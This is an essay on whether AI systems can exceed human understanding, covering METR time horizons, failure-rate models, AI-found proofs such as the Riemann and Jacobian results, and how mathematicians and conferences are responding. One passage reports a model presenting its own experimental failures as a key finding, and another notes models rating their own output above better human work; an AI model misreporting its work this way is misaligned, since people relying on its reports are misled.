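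In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it writes. If the input has *n* tokens and the transformer writes only about log *n* steps, it can't tell whether a map of one-way streets contains a route between two points, assuming that some standard conjectures hold. With about *n* steps, it can recognise every regular pattern, including the cups example. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve efficiently. With no limit on the number of steps, they can simulate any Turing machine.

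Some of this does not depend on any conjecture. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) sets out two known bounds for a transformer that writes *r* steps. The transformer can do anything a Turing machine does in about *r* steps, and a Turing machine can simulate the transformer in roughly *r*² + *n*² steps. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems need nearly *n*³ steps on a Turing machine. A transformer can solve these problems if it writes *n*³ steps, but not if it writes only *n*.

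Merrill and Sabharwal point out that writing that much is often impractical. For an input of 1,000 tokens, *n*³ steps means a billion tokens of text, which would take almost four months to write at 100 tokens a second. A network can also repeat its layers internally before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such looped transformers can do at least as much as a deterministic chain of thought with the same number of repetitions. The newsletter Latent Space describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as "lightly looped", so the depth of the newest models may not be entirely fixed.

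These theorems idealise the machine, typically by letting the precision of its numbers grow with the length of the text. They show only that *some* setting of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would work. Nothing guarantees that training will find that setting. Deutsch thinks an ape's brain could run a human intellect if someone wired the program into it. Similarly, a weak transformer may not contain a useful program, even though its design can support any program.

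### From two seconds to twelve hours

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, produces the most widely used measure of how long a task an AI can manage. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's time horizon as the length of task it completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. Each AI attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve to the AI's success rate at different task lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

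The figures for the first two models below come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post by a forecaster.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Multiple of GPT-2's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | early 2025 | 50 minutes | 1,500 |
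| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | about 4,100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | about 21,600 |

In seven years, the time horizon grew more than twenty-thousandfold within one family of designs. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that the horizon had recently grown about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow again.

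The latest figures are rough. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of those it had to estimate how long a person would take. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The time horizon also doesn't measure how long an AI works unattended, since AIs usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. And the people METR hires are new to each project, so a task that takes them two hours might take a regular employee much less time.

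Even if the twelve-hour figure were wrong by a factor of three, we could still infer almost nothing from universality about what one of these models can do. Deutsch could answer that the models differ in their programs, where he expects important differences. But he also expects the ability to explain to appear in a single jump, and the time horizon has risen fairly smoothly. This is only weak evidence against him, because a program can fix a bug or train a small network without creating anything Deutsch would recognise as an explanation.

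### How success falls with the length of a task

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) noticed that METR's data fitted a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then halves each time the task lengthens by the agent's 50 per cent horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord compared this to radioactive decay, with the horizon as the agent's half-life. One reason he gives for the pattern, in Forethought's web version of the paper, is that a task may consist of many steps, any of which can end the attempt, as in the error formula for human reasoning.

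Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted a slightly more flexible curve to the same data, and Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result in February 2026. If *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's original rule. When *k* is less than 1, the risk of failure per minute declines as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated a *k* of about 0.6 for AI agents, with little change from older models to newer ones, and about 0.37 for people. The next table shows what these values imply for an AI and a person with the same 50 per cent horizon.

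| Length of task | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hundredth of the horizon | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| One-tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

On these estimates, people do better than AIs on very long tasks and worse on short ones. People may be better at noticing and repairing their mistakes, but the data don't establish this, because the two curves partly measure different things. The people in METR's study could fail by giving up or by running out of time after eight hours, whereas the AIs failed only by submitting wrong answers.

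A declining failure rate can also appear when no agent becomes more reliable during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour for an agent, and the rest are easy, with a half-life of nine hours. The agent fails 29 per cent of the time in the first hour. Of the attempts that survive, 22 per cent fail in the second hour and 17 per cent in the third, because a shrinking share of the surviving attempts are on hard tasks. METR's results show a mixture of this sort. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

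The uncertainty is greatest at high reliability, which a long argument needs. With a horizon of 12 hours, the constant rate implies that an AI succeeds 99 per cent of the time at tasks of about ten minutes. A *k* of 0.6 reduces this to about 37 seconds. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99 per cent horizon some 20 times as long as his. Hamilton objects that METR's curve makes failure on very short tasks almost impossible, although even the best systems make some random errors. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's curve but says that nobody knows which is right.

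### Guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures a different kind of error with a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The firm takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In November 2026, this rate was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, it was 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon did much better, at 11 per cent and 4 per cent respectively.

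These percentages don't measure how much each model knows. If two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, the one with a guessing rate of 59 per cent gives about 24 wrong answers and leaves 16 blank, while the one with a rate of 4 per cent gives one or two wrong answers. Someone who relies on the first model has to check all 84 of its answers to find the wrong ones.

The academics in Halford's experiment lost confidence as the graphs got harder, whereas a model that guesses more than half the time gives no such warning. But leading models of the same period differ on this measure by a factor of almost 15, so the weakness probably comes from how companies train them rather than from a general limit of transformers. The test also concerns facts, and a model that guesses at dates might not guess in a proof.

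### How much text a model can use at once

A model's context window is the amount of text it can use to produce the next token. GPT-2 could take in 1,024 tokens, or two or three pages. By 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million, which is more than *War and Peace*. Everything in the window is directly available to the network's attention, so the window is more like a desk with every page lying open than like human working memory, which holds three to five chunks.

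Models don't always make good use of the text they are given. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 questions, each with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The model answered about 76 per cent of the questions correctly when that document came first, but only about 54 per cent when it was in the middle. With no documents, it answered 56 per cent correctly from its training alone.

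In earlier tests, the question and the hidden sentence often shared words, so a model could find the sentence by matching them. NoLiMa (2025), a later test by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, removed this cue. Its text might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3 per cent of such questions correctly in short texts but only 69.7 per cent in texts of 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its advertised context window. Most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score.

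The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may have much less of this weakness. The studies show that the size of a model's window is separate from its ability to use that window. More hardware can directly increase the size, even though ordinary attention requires four times as many comparisons between tokens when the text doubles in length. The ability to use the window depends on what the network has learned to look for.

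### Learning from thousands of years of text

Machines have needed far more examples than people to learn the same things. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, the Princeton psychologist Griffiths (2020) notes that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on over 400 billion tokens. A person talking nonstop at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to say that much. A child probably hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, so GPT-3 got roughly 4,000 times as much language. Meta later trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which would take some 190,000 years to say.

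This ratio overstates the difference in learning ability, since GPT-3 also read about law, chemistry and programming, which few 13-year-olds know much about. Children also inherit some of what a language model has to learn from its data. Griffiths suggests thinking of evolution as a long period of training before birth, which gives people a strong inductive bias, meaning a tendency to draw some conclusions rather than others from the same evidence. In the BabyLM challenge of 2023, teams trained small models on at most 100 million words, and the best entries rivalled much larger models on tests of grammar.

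A trained model can also learn from a few examples in its context window, without any change to its weights. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests a similar ability with unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules by acting. In OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, says that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. So on these games, it is no longer true that people need fewer tries than machines.

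However, the score depends heavily on the model's tools. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent with a particularly powerful set of tools and 63 per cent with the standard set. This is a clear case of augmentation, because the weights were the same both times. A statement such as "the model learns as fast as a person" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tools.

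A standard model loses what it learned in context when the session ends, unless it saves notes, and its weights stay the same until its developers train it again. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 per cent of runs at base difficulty. A human player improves by playing, but most of this improvement presumably came from companies releasing new models, so it is evidence of how fast the industry advances more than of how fast any one model learns.

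### An office job and the Riemann hypothesis

The research organisation Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, published in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. Epoch graded the results by the standard it applies to its staff, with 100 per cent meaning that it could hand the task over to the model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 per cent. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

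In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It gave them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean one. The models were better at well-defined work, and Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt.

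Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a second round of tests in November, in which again none of six models met the standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch's general capabilities index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

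The mathematical results of the same year look like the work of a different kind of system. FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of very hard unpublished problems, and models could solve fewer than 2 per cent of them when Epoch introduced it in 2024. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that AI proved this weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis in October and that human experts have since worked through the proof. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that in November physicists appointed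 by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics.

On 20 November came the Riemann hypothesis itself, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how irregularly the prime numbers can occur. It implies, for instance, that the standard estimate of how many primes lie below 10²⁰ is wrong by at most about 18 billion, out of some 2.2 billion billion. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude. By his own account, Alpöge began in a simpler setting and then steered the search to another in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made a suggestion that proved crucial to a late part of the proof. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every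 step. It runs to about 17 million lines, and two Lean organisations endorsed it the next day. (Whether anyone understands it yet is a separate matter.)

Systems that prove such theorems can still fail at ordinary office work, partly because their ability varies by subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 on the software index. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and has found that AIs do worse on messier tasks.

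A model that made only one uncorrected mistake in every million lines would have about one chance in 24 million of writing 17 million lines without a mistake. It can succeed only because Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and the earlier results, as *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains. The model can then discard a failed step and try another.

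A checker also makes a low success rate acceptable. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt. In 5,000 independent attempts, it has a better than 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once, and the checker can identify the attempt that worked. No program can pick out a good chart or research plan from thousands of bad ones. Epoch's staff have to get such things right in one or two tries, and the test held the models to the same standard.

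The mathematical results show that AI systems can produce arguments that nobody supplied to them, the ability Deutsch finds missing in an ordinary computer. Epoch's test shows that a system can have this ability and still judge simpler matters poorly. If the ability to explain is all or nothing, as Deutsch holds, it is hard to say whether such a system has it.

### Which limits machines can escape

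Griffiths argues that limits on time, computation and communication give human intelligence its particular character. A person has less than a million hours to learn everything, one brain that can't be made larger, and no way to copy its contents into another brain. On this account, people learn quickly because their time is short, divide problems into parts because they can't handle the whole, and teach one another because their knowledge would otherwise be lost when they died.

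Machines also have finite time and computation, but their owners can often buy more. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played many human lifetimes of Go against itself before it beat one of the world's best players. More hardware can allow a longer chain of thought, a larger context window or more training. Extra computation can also replace the compact methods that people rely on. Computers have found that any position of the Rubik's cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but they store the shortest solutions in an enormous table. People can't memorize that table, so the fastest human solvers use methods that fit into a short booklet and take around 50 moves.

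Of these limits, the one on communication applies least to machines. Developers can copy a trained model as often as they like, and every copy starts with everything the original learned, whereas each person new to a subject has to learn it for themselves. Copies can also divide up a job and work on the parts at the same time.

Running copies of a model in parallel only helps if the job has separate parts. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 copies could finish them in the time of one. When debugging a complicated program, a second copy has to wait for the first, because each repair may reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. The same is true of any calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before, which is why transformers had to write out their steps.

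Copies of a model are also poor at catching one another's mistakes. Programmers working separately made the same errors more often than expected by chance, and identical models should share even more of their errors. A different model would be a better checker, and the proof assistant Lean is better still for proofs. Models are still worse than good human reviewers at assessing work that can only be judged subjectively, at least on Epoch's evidence. In the November test, the models tended to prefer their own output to better work by people.

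## Cases where tools, colleagues and AI carried people past what one mind could follow

When an AI system finds a proof and a program checks it, people can rely on the theorem without knowing why it is true. Deutsch's main answer to the objection that people have limited resources is that they can also use machines to understand more. He told Patel that speed and memory "can be augmented to the level of any other entity", so he regards a gap in hardware as "easily fixable".

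Deutsch's argument is about parity, so he only has to show that people could build and use whatever gives another mind its advantage. He doesn't have to show that people can follow every argument today, or say how fast a brain could run. He also thinks that people have memory to spare. For example, he can play the piano and drive a car, but used neither skill while he talked to Patel. But that example concerns long-term storage, and people run out of working memory much sooner.

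"Augmentation" could mean that one person understands something with the help of tools, such as paper, a computer or an AI assistant. It could also mean that a community understands something that no single member does, or that a person would understand something with extra hardware joined to the brain. Nobody can test the third meaning yet, because the hardware hasn't been built. Mathematics offers good tests of the other two, because checking that a proof is correct is clearly a different job from explaining why it works.

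In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors, none of whom could vouch for every part of it. He thought we must either accept that people can know something without having the evidence for it, or say that the group knows it and no individual does. Understanding seems harder to share than knowledge, since someone can know that a theorem is true because an expert says so, but doesn't come to understand it that way.

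### Ten thousand pages about finite simple groups

In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the finite groups that don't break down into smaller ones, and all finite groups are built from them, roughly as whole numbers are built from primes. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ operations.

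About 100 mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups in some 500 articles totaling more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete. But one large case, the quasithin groups, depended on Geoffrey Mason's unfinished manuscript of about 800 pages. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. No referee could have found this gap by checking the published articles one at a time, because the missing part was not in any of them. Only a few specialists knew how the pieces fitted together.

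Aschbacher has written that nobody can write out such a long argument without mistakes, though he expected any remaining ones to be repairable. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon therefore started a second-generation proof to put the whole argument in one place. The first volume appeared in 1994, two years after Gorenstein's death, and the tenth in 2023, with more to come. The three had hoped the proof would take about 5,000 pages, but it is already longer than that if we include Aschbacher and Smith's part.

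In 2015 Stephen Ornes reported in Scientific American that the project's remaining leaders, then in their 60s and 70s, worried that the knowledge would die with them. A younger mathematician, Inna Capdeboscq, has since joined as a co-author. The articles will survive in libraries, but collective understanding also depends on people who know how the articles fit together. If those people die without successors, someone will have to work it out again.

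In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, cites the classification as an argument that no individual can fully absorb. That may overstate it. At 2,000 hours a year, reading 10,000 pages takes five years at an hour a page, or 20 years at four hours a page. A specialist could do this within a career, though they might have forgotten the early parts by the end. Mathematicians divided up the work because that was much quicker, so the classification doesn't show that one mind could never follow the whole proof.

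### A proof that exhausted its referees

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that nobody can pack equal balls more densely than a greengrocer stacks oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. Hales reduced the infinitely many possible packings to about 5,000 configurations, and his computer then solved roughly 100,000 optimisation problems to rule out any denser packing.

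A panel of 12 referees worked on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture for about four years. They reported that they were 99 per cent certain of it but could not certify the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that they had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". In 2003 Hales began to rewrite the proof in a language that a computer could check line by line. He and 21 co-authors finished in 2014, 16 years after he announced the proof.

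Hales could explain the strategy of the proof before anyone had fully checked it. For most of the configurations, though, he knew only that the program had ruled them out. He understands the theorem in the sense that he knows why it is enough to check a finite list of rival configurations and how to eliminate each one, but nobody understands it if that requires knowing why every rival fails.

### A counterexample explained within a day

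The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns rules that use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length. Keller conjectured that if such a rule never sends two neighbouring inputs to the same output, it never sends two distant inputs to the same output either.

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes how casually he did so on the social network X. The rule takes three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. If we write *a* for 1 + *xy*, its three outputs are:

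- *a*³*z* + *y*²*a*(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*xa*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows school algebra can confirm this in a few minutes. Calculating the rule's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the rule stretches small regions, gives −2 everywhere, which confirms that neighbouring inputs never collide. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the counterexample with a proof assistant on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

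Finding such a rule is much harder. The next day, the mathematician Terence Tao explained why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The determinant of a rule like this could contain about 1,300 terms besides the constant, all of which must cancel. Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 adjustable coefficients in total, so a blind search would almost certainly fail.

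Tao's explanation, which builds on an earlier one by others, starts with multiplication. Multiplying *x* − 1 by (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) gives *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6. Someone who sees only this cubic can't tell whether the first factor was *x* − 1, *x* − 2 or *x* − 3, so three different inputs give the same output. But someone who already knows that the factor was close to *x* − 1 can recover it exactly, because a small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly. Multiplication therefore behaves as the counterexample must, since distant inputs can give the same output but neighbouring ones never do, provided the two factors have no root in common.

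The pairs of factors have too many dimensions, so Tao takes a three-dimensional slice through them. He then shows that one kind of slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional complex space, which turns multiplication into Alpöge's rule. He calls this last fact a miracle. He can verify it by calculation but says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. He also used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations.

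This case supports Deutsch's view well. No one had settled the conjecture in 87 years, yet once a machine had found the counterexample, a person with tools could explain nearly all of it within a day. The explanation was short because it relied mostly on a familiar fact about multiplying polynomials.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody can explain

Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to more than 250,000 pages in written form, so Alpöge released it only as Lean code (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the code's 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code that people had ever written.

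Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Lean community declared its "full confidence" in the proof after spending a day checking the answers to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted earlier in November. The questions were whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the statement, and whether it relies on a bug in Lean's core. Only the first question requires a person to understand number theory, and only enough to read the statement.

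No one can yet explain the proof as a whole. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don’t even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge has written that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Torres reports that number theorist Filippo Nuccio sees most of the number theory of the last 50 years in the proof, and that Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil its ideas.

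On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same hypothesis without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Hales's referees had worked for four years before giving up. So AI now also speeds up the checking of ordinary written proofs, though finding a mistake in a proof takes much less understanding than explaining a correct one.

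### What a solution used to show

Mathematicians were already arguing about this gap in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone in the history of mathematics. The next day, 25 winners of the Fields Medal issued a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that AI companies' race to solve them was harming mathematics. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

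After someone solves a famous problem, the signatories write, other mathematicians normally give talks about the solution, discuss it and simplify it, and eventually a textbook presents it to students. Some ideas take decades or centuries to reach the wider public. When people did all the solving, at least one person understood each new proof. The Riemann proof shows that a solution is no longer good evidence that anyone understands it.

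In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees with much of the declaration but thinks that mathematicians differ in their aims. Some solve problems because they want above all to understand, while others want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps. He doesn't want to call either temperament wrong.

Gowers also gives an example of what people learn from trying to solve a problem. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and began with the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers always leads to a constant, *n*!. He did not come close to proving the theorem, but when he later studied polynomials he understood them better than he otherwise would have. If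 a machine had given him the proof at 11, he would have skipped this work and learned less.

Nguyen is more relaxed. He points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and he thinks it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces. He is right about ordinary practice, and the classification of finite simple groups did have a community of mathematicians to interpret it. But when a mathematician borrows a theorem from a colleague, somebody usually understands it fully, whereas nobody yet fully understands the Riemann proof.

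Universities and journals also give people little reason to join the village. M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, objects that mathematics has long rewarded people for producing papers, so mathematicians can hardly blame machines for doing so efficiently. In a summer 2026 lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao proposed giving less credit for being first to prove a result and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining proofs and finding better ones.

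In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagined mathematical progress stalling even though AI is better than people at mathematics. He says this scenario is not a prediction. A month later, in *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) argued that human understanding can deepen even as the production of mathematics depends on it less. The two essays are compatible, because in both the outcome depends on how universities and other institutions adapt.

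### Explaining a paper on video

STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, has changed its rules. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or its field. People who write such papers probably could not answer questions about their result or say what to study next.

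STOC 2027 requires a video for every paper, in which at least one author explains it. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should last 20 to 30 minutes and reflect the authors' own understanding. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Authors and reviewers may use language models. No author may submit more than five papers.

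A video is some evidence that an author understands a proof, because it is hard to talk for 25 minutes about a proof you have never thought about. But the author could rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why a step is necessary. The rule also accepts a single speaker, so a paper with six authors can pass even if only one of them understands it. If several authors speak, each might understand only their own part.

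STOC lists 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. The organisers had expected between 1,200 and 1,600. The videos alone would run for almost 700 hours. If three of the 99 committee members read every paper, each member would have about 50 to read between November and STOC's decisions on 1 February. At four hours a paper, that is 200 hours of work, more than twice as much as with 800 submissions. Outside reviewers and language models will do some of this work, but authors can use AI to write papers faster than the committee can add readers.

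### Whether a network could contain a concept we can't grasp

All of these cases involve length or difficulty, but Rees suggested that some concepts might be beyond us altogether. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network do, usually assume that people can understand any method a network learns that also works on new data. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this assumption the principle of explanatory optimism. If it is true, networks contain no useful concepts that humans can't understand.

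Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument draws on Deutsch. Data reflect regularities in the world, so a network that does well on new data must have captured some of them. Its internal workings therefore amount to an implicit explanation that researchers can try to extract. An extracted explanation is faithful only if its intermediate steps, and not just its answers, match the network's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and argue that interpretability research would be hopeless without it. That gives researchers a good reason to work as if the principle were true, but it isn't evidence for the principle.

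Some evidence suggests that people can understand what machines have learned. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. They found that it turned the numbers into angles and combined them with trigonometry, a method any mathematician can follow. That same year, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any person, and showed examples of them to four grandmasters. All four then found more of the program's moves in new positions than they had before.

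There is also evidence that networks use patterns people don't notice. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people saw no difference, but a network mistook, say, a dog for a cat. They labelled the altered dog "cat" and trained a second network only on pictures like this, nearly all of which looked mislabelled to people. The second network classified more than 60 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, where guessing would have given 10 per cent. The invisible patterns must therefore carry real information about cats and dogs. This doesn't show that people can't understand the patterns, since people understand ultraviolet light without being able to see it.

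A more serious doubt is about size. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty shortcuts, and their principle doesn't guarantee a neat account of those. But even a method that works well might consist of millions of parts, each simple enough to understand. The Riemann proof is already like this. Lean accepts a new definition only if it is built from earlier ones, so every concept in the proof is ultimately built from concepts that people wrote. In that sense the proof contains nothing alien, yet nobody can explain it. Explanatory optimism could be true of every part of a system even if the whole were too long for anyone to follow in a lifetime.

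### From finding proofs to reading them

The next table shows how long some of these arguments would take to read at an hour a page and 2,000 hours a year. The figure for Hales's proof leaves out the computer calculations.

| Argument | Approximate length | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | less than a page | less than an hour |
| Hales's proof, text only | 250 pages | 6 weeks |
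| Classification of finite simple groups | 10,000 pages | 5 years |
| Riemann hypothesis, written versions | 250,000 pages | 125 years |

Tools have removed some limits completely. Nobody has to search for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture any more, and Lean checked in a day what no panel of referees could have checked in their lifetimes. But people who want to understand the results still have to read them and connect them to what they already know. Suppose a mathematician spends 900 hours looking for a proof and 100 hours reading it and working out what it means. An AI that finds the proof instantly makes the project ten times as fast, but a better AI can't speed it up further unless it also reduces the 100 hours.

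AI may well make long proofs easier to follow. Tao's chatbot helped him digest a result, and an AI could both find a proof and rewrite it. Someone would have to shorten the Riemann proof by a factor of 25 to match the length of the classification, and a version that short may not exist. In over 30 years, the second-generation proof of the classification has shortened the original by much less than that, but people wrote it by hand.

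For now, a careful user of AI still reads everything at the end. Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris, describes his practice in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). He gives each promising argument from a model to two or three other models and asks them to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat the models' agreement as conclusive, because their errors aren't independent.

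Hardware joined to the brain could remove the limit on reading too. Someone who thought and read a hundred times as fast could get through 250,000 pages in 15 months. Deutsch told Patel that a person's existing ideas must be "conceptually ready" for new ones, so this reader would still have to learn the number theory first, but could learn that faster as well. If people can build such hardware, Deutsch's defence works against any limit that comes only from a proof's length.

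Brain implants so far do much less. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the brains of a small group of epilepsy patients with patterns recorded from the same patients, and improved their memory by about a third. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues described an implant that let a woman communicate at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of ordinary speech, after she had lost the ability to speak clearly. Neither device lets a person think faster or hold more ideas in mind than a healthy adult can. Companies can add hardware to an AI system whenever they can afford it. Deutsch gives a reason to think people could eventually add hardware to their own brains, but no reason to expect it before AI has produced far more mathematics than unaugmented people have time to read.

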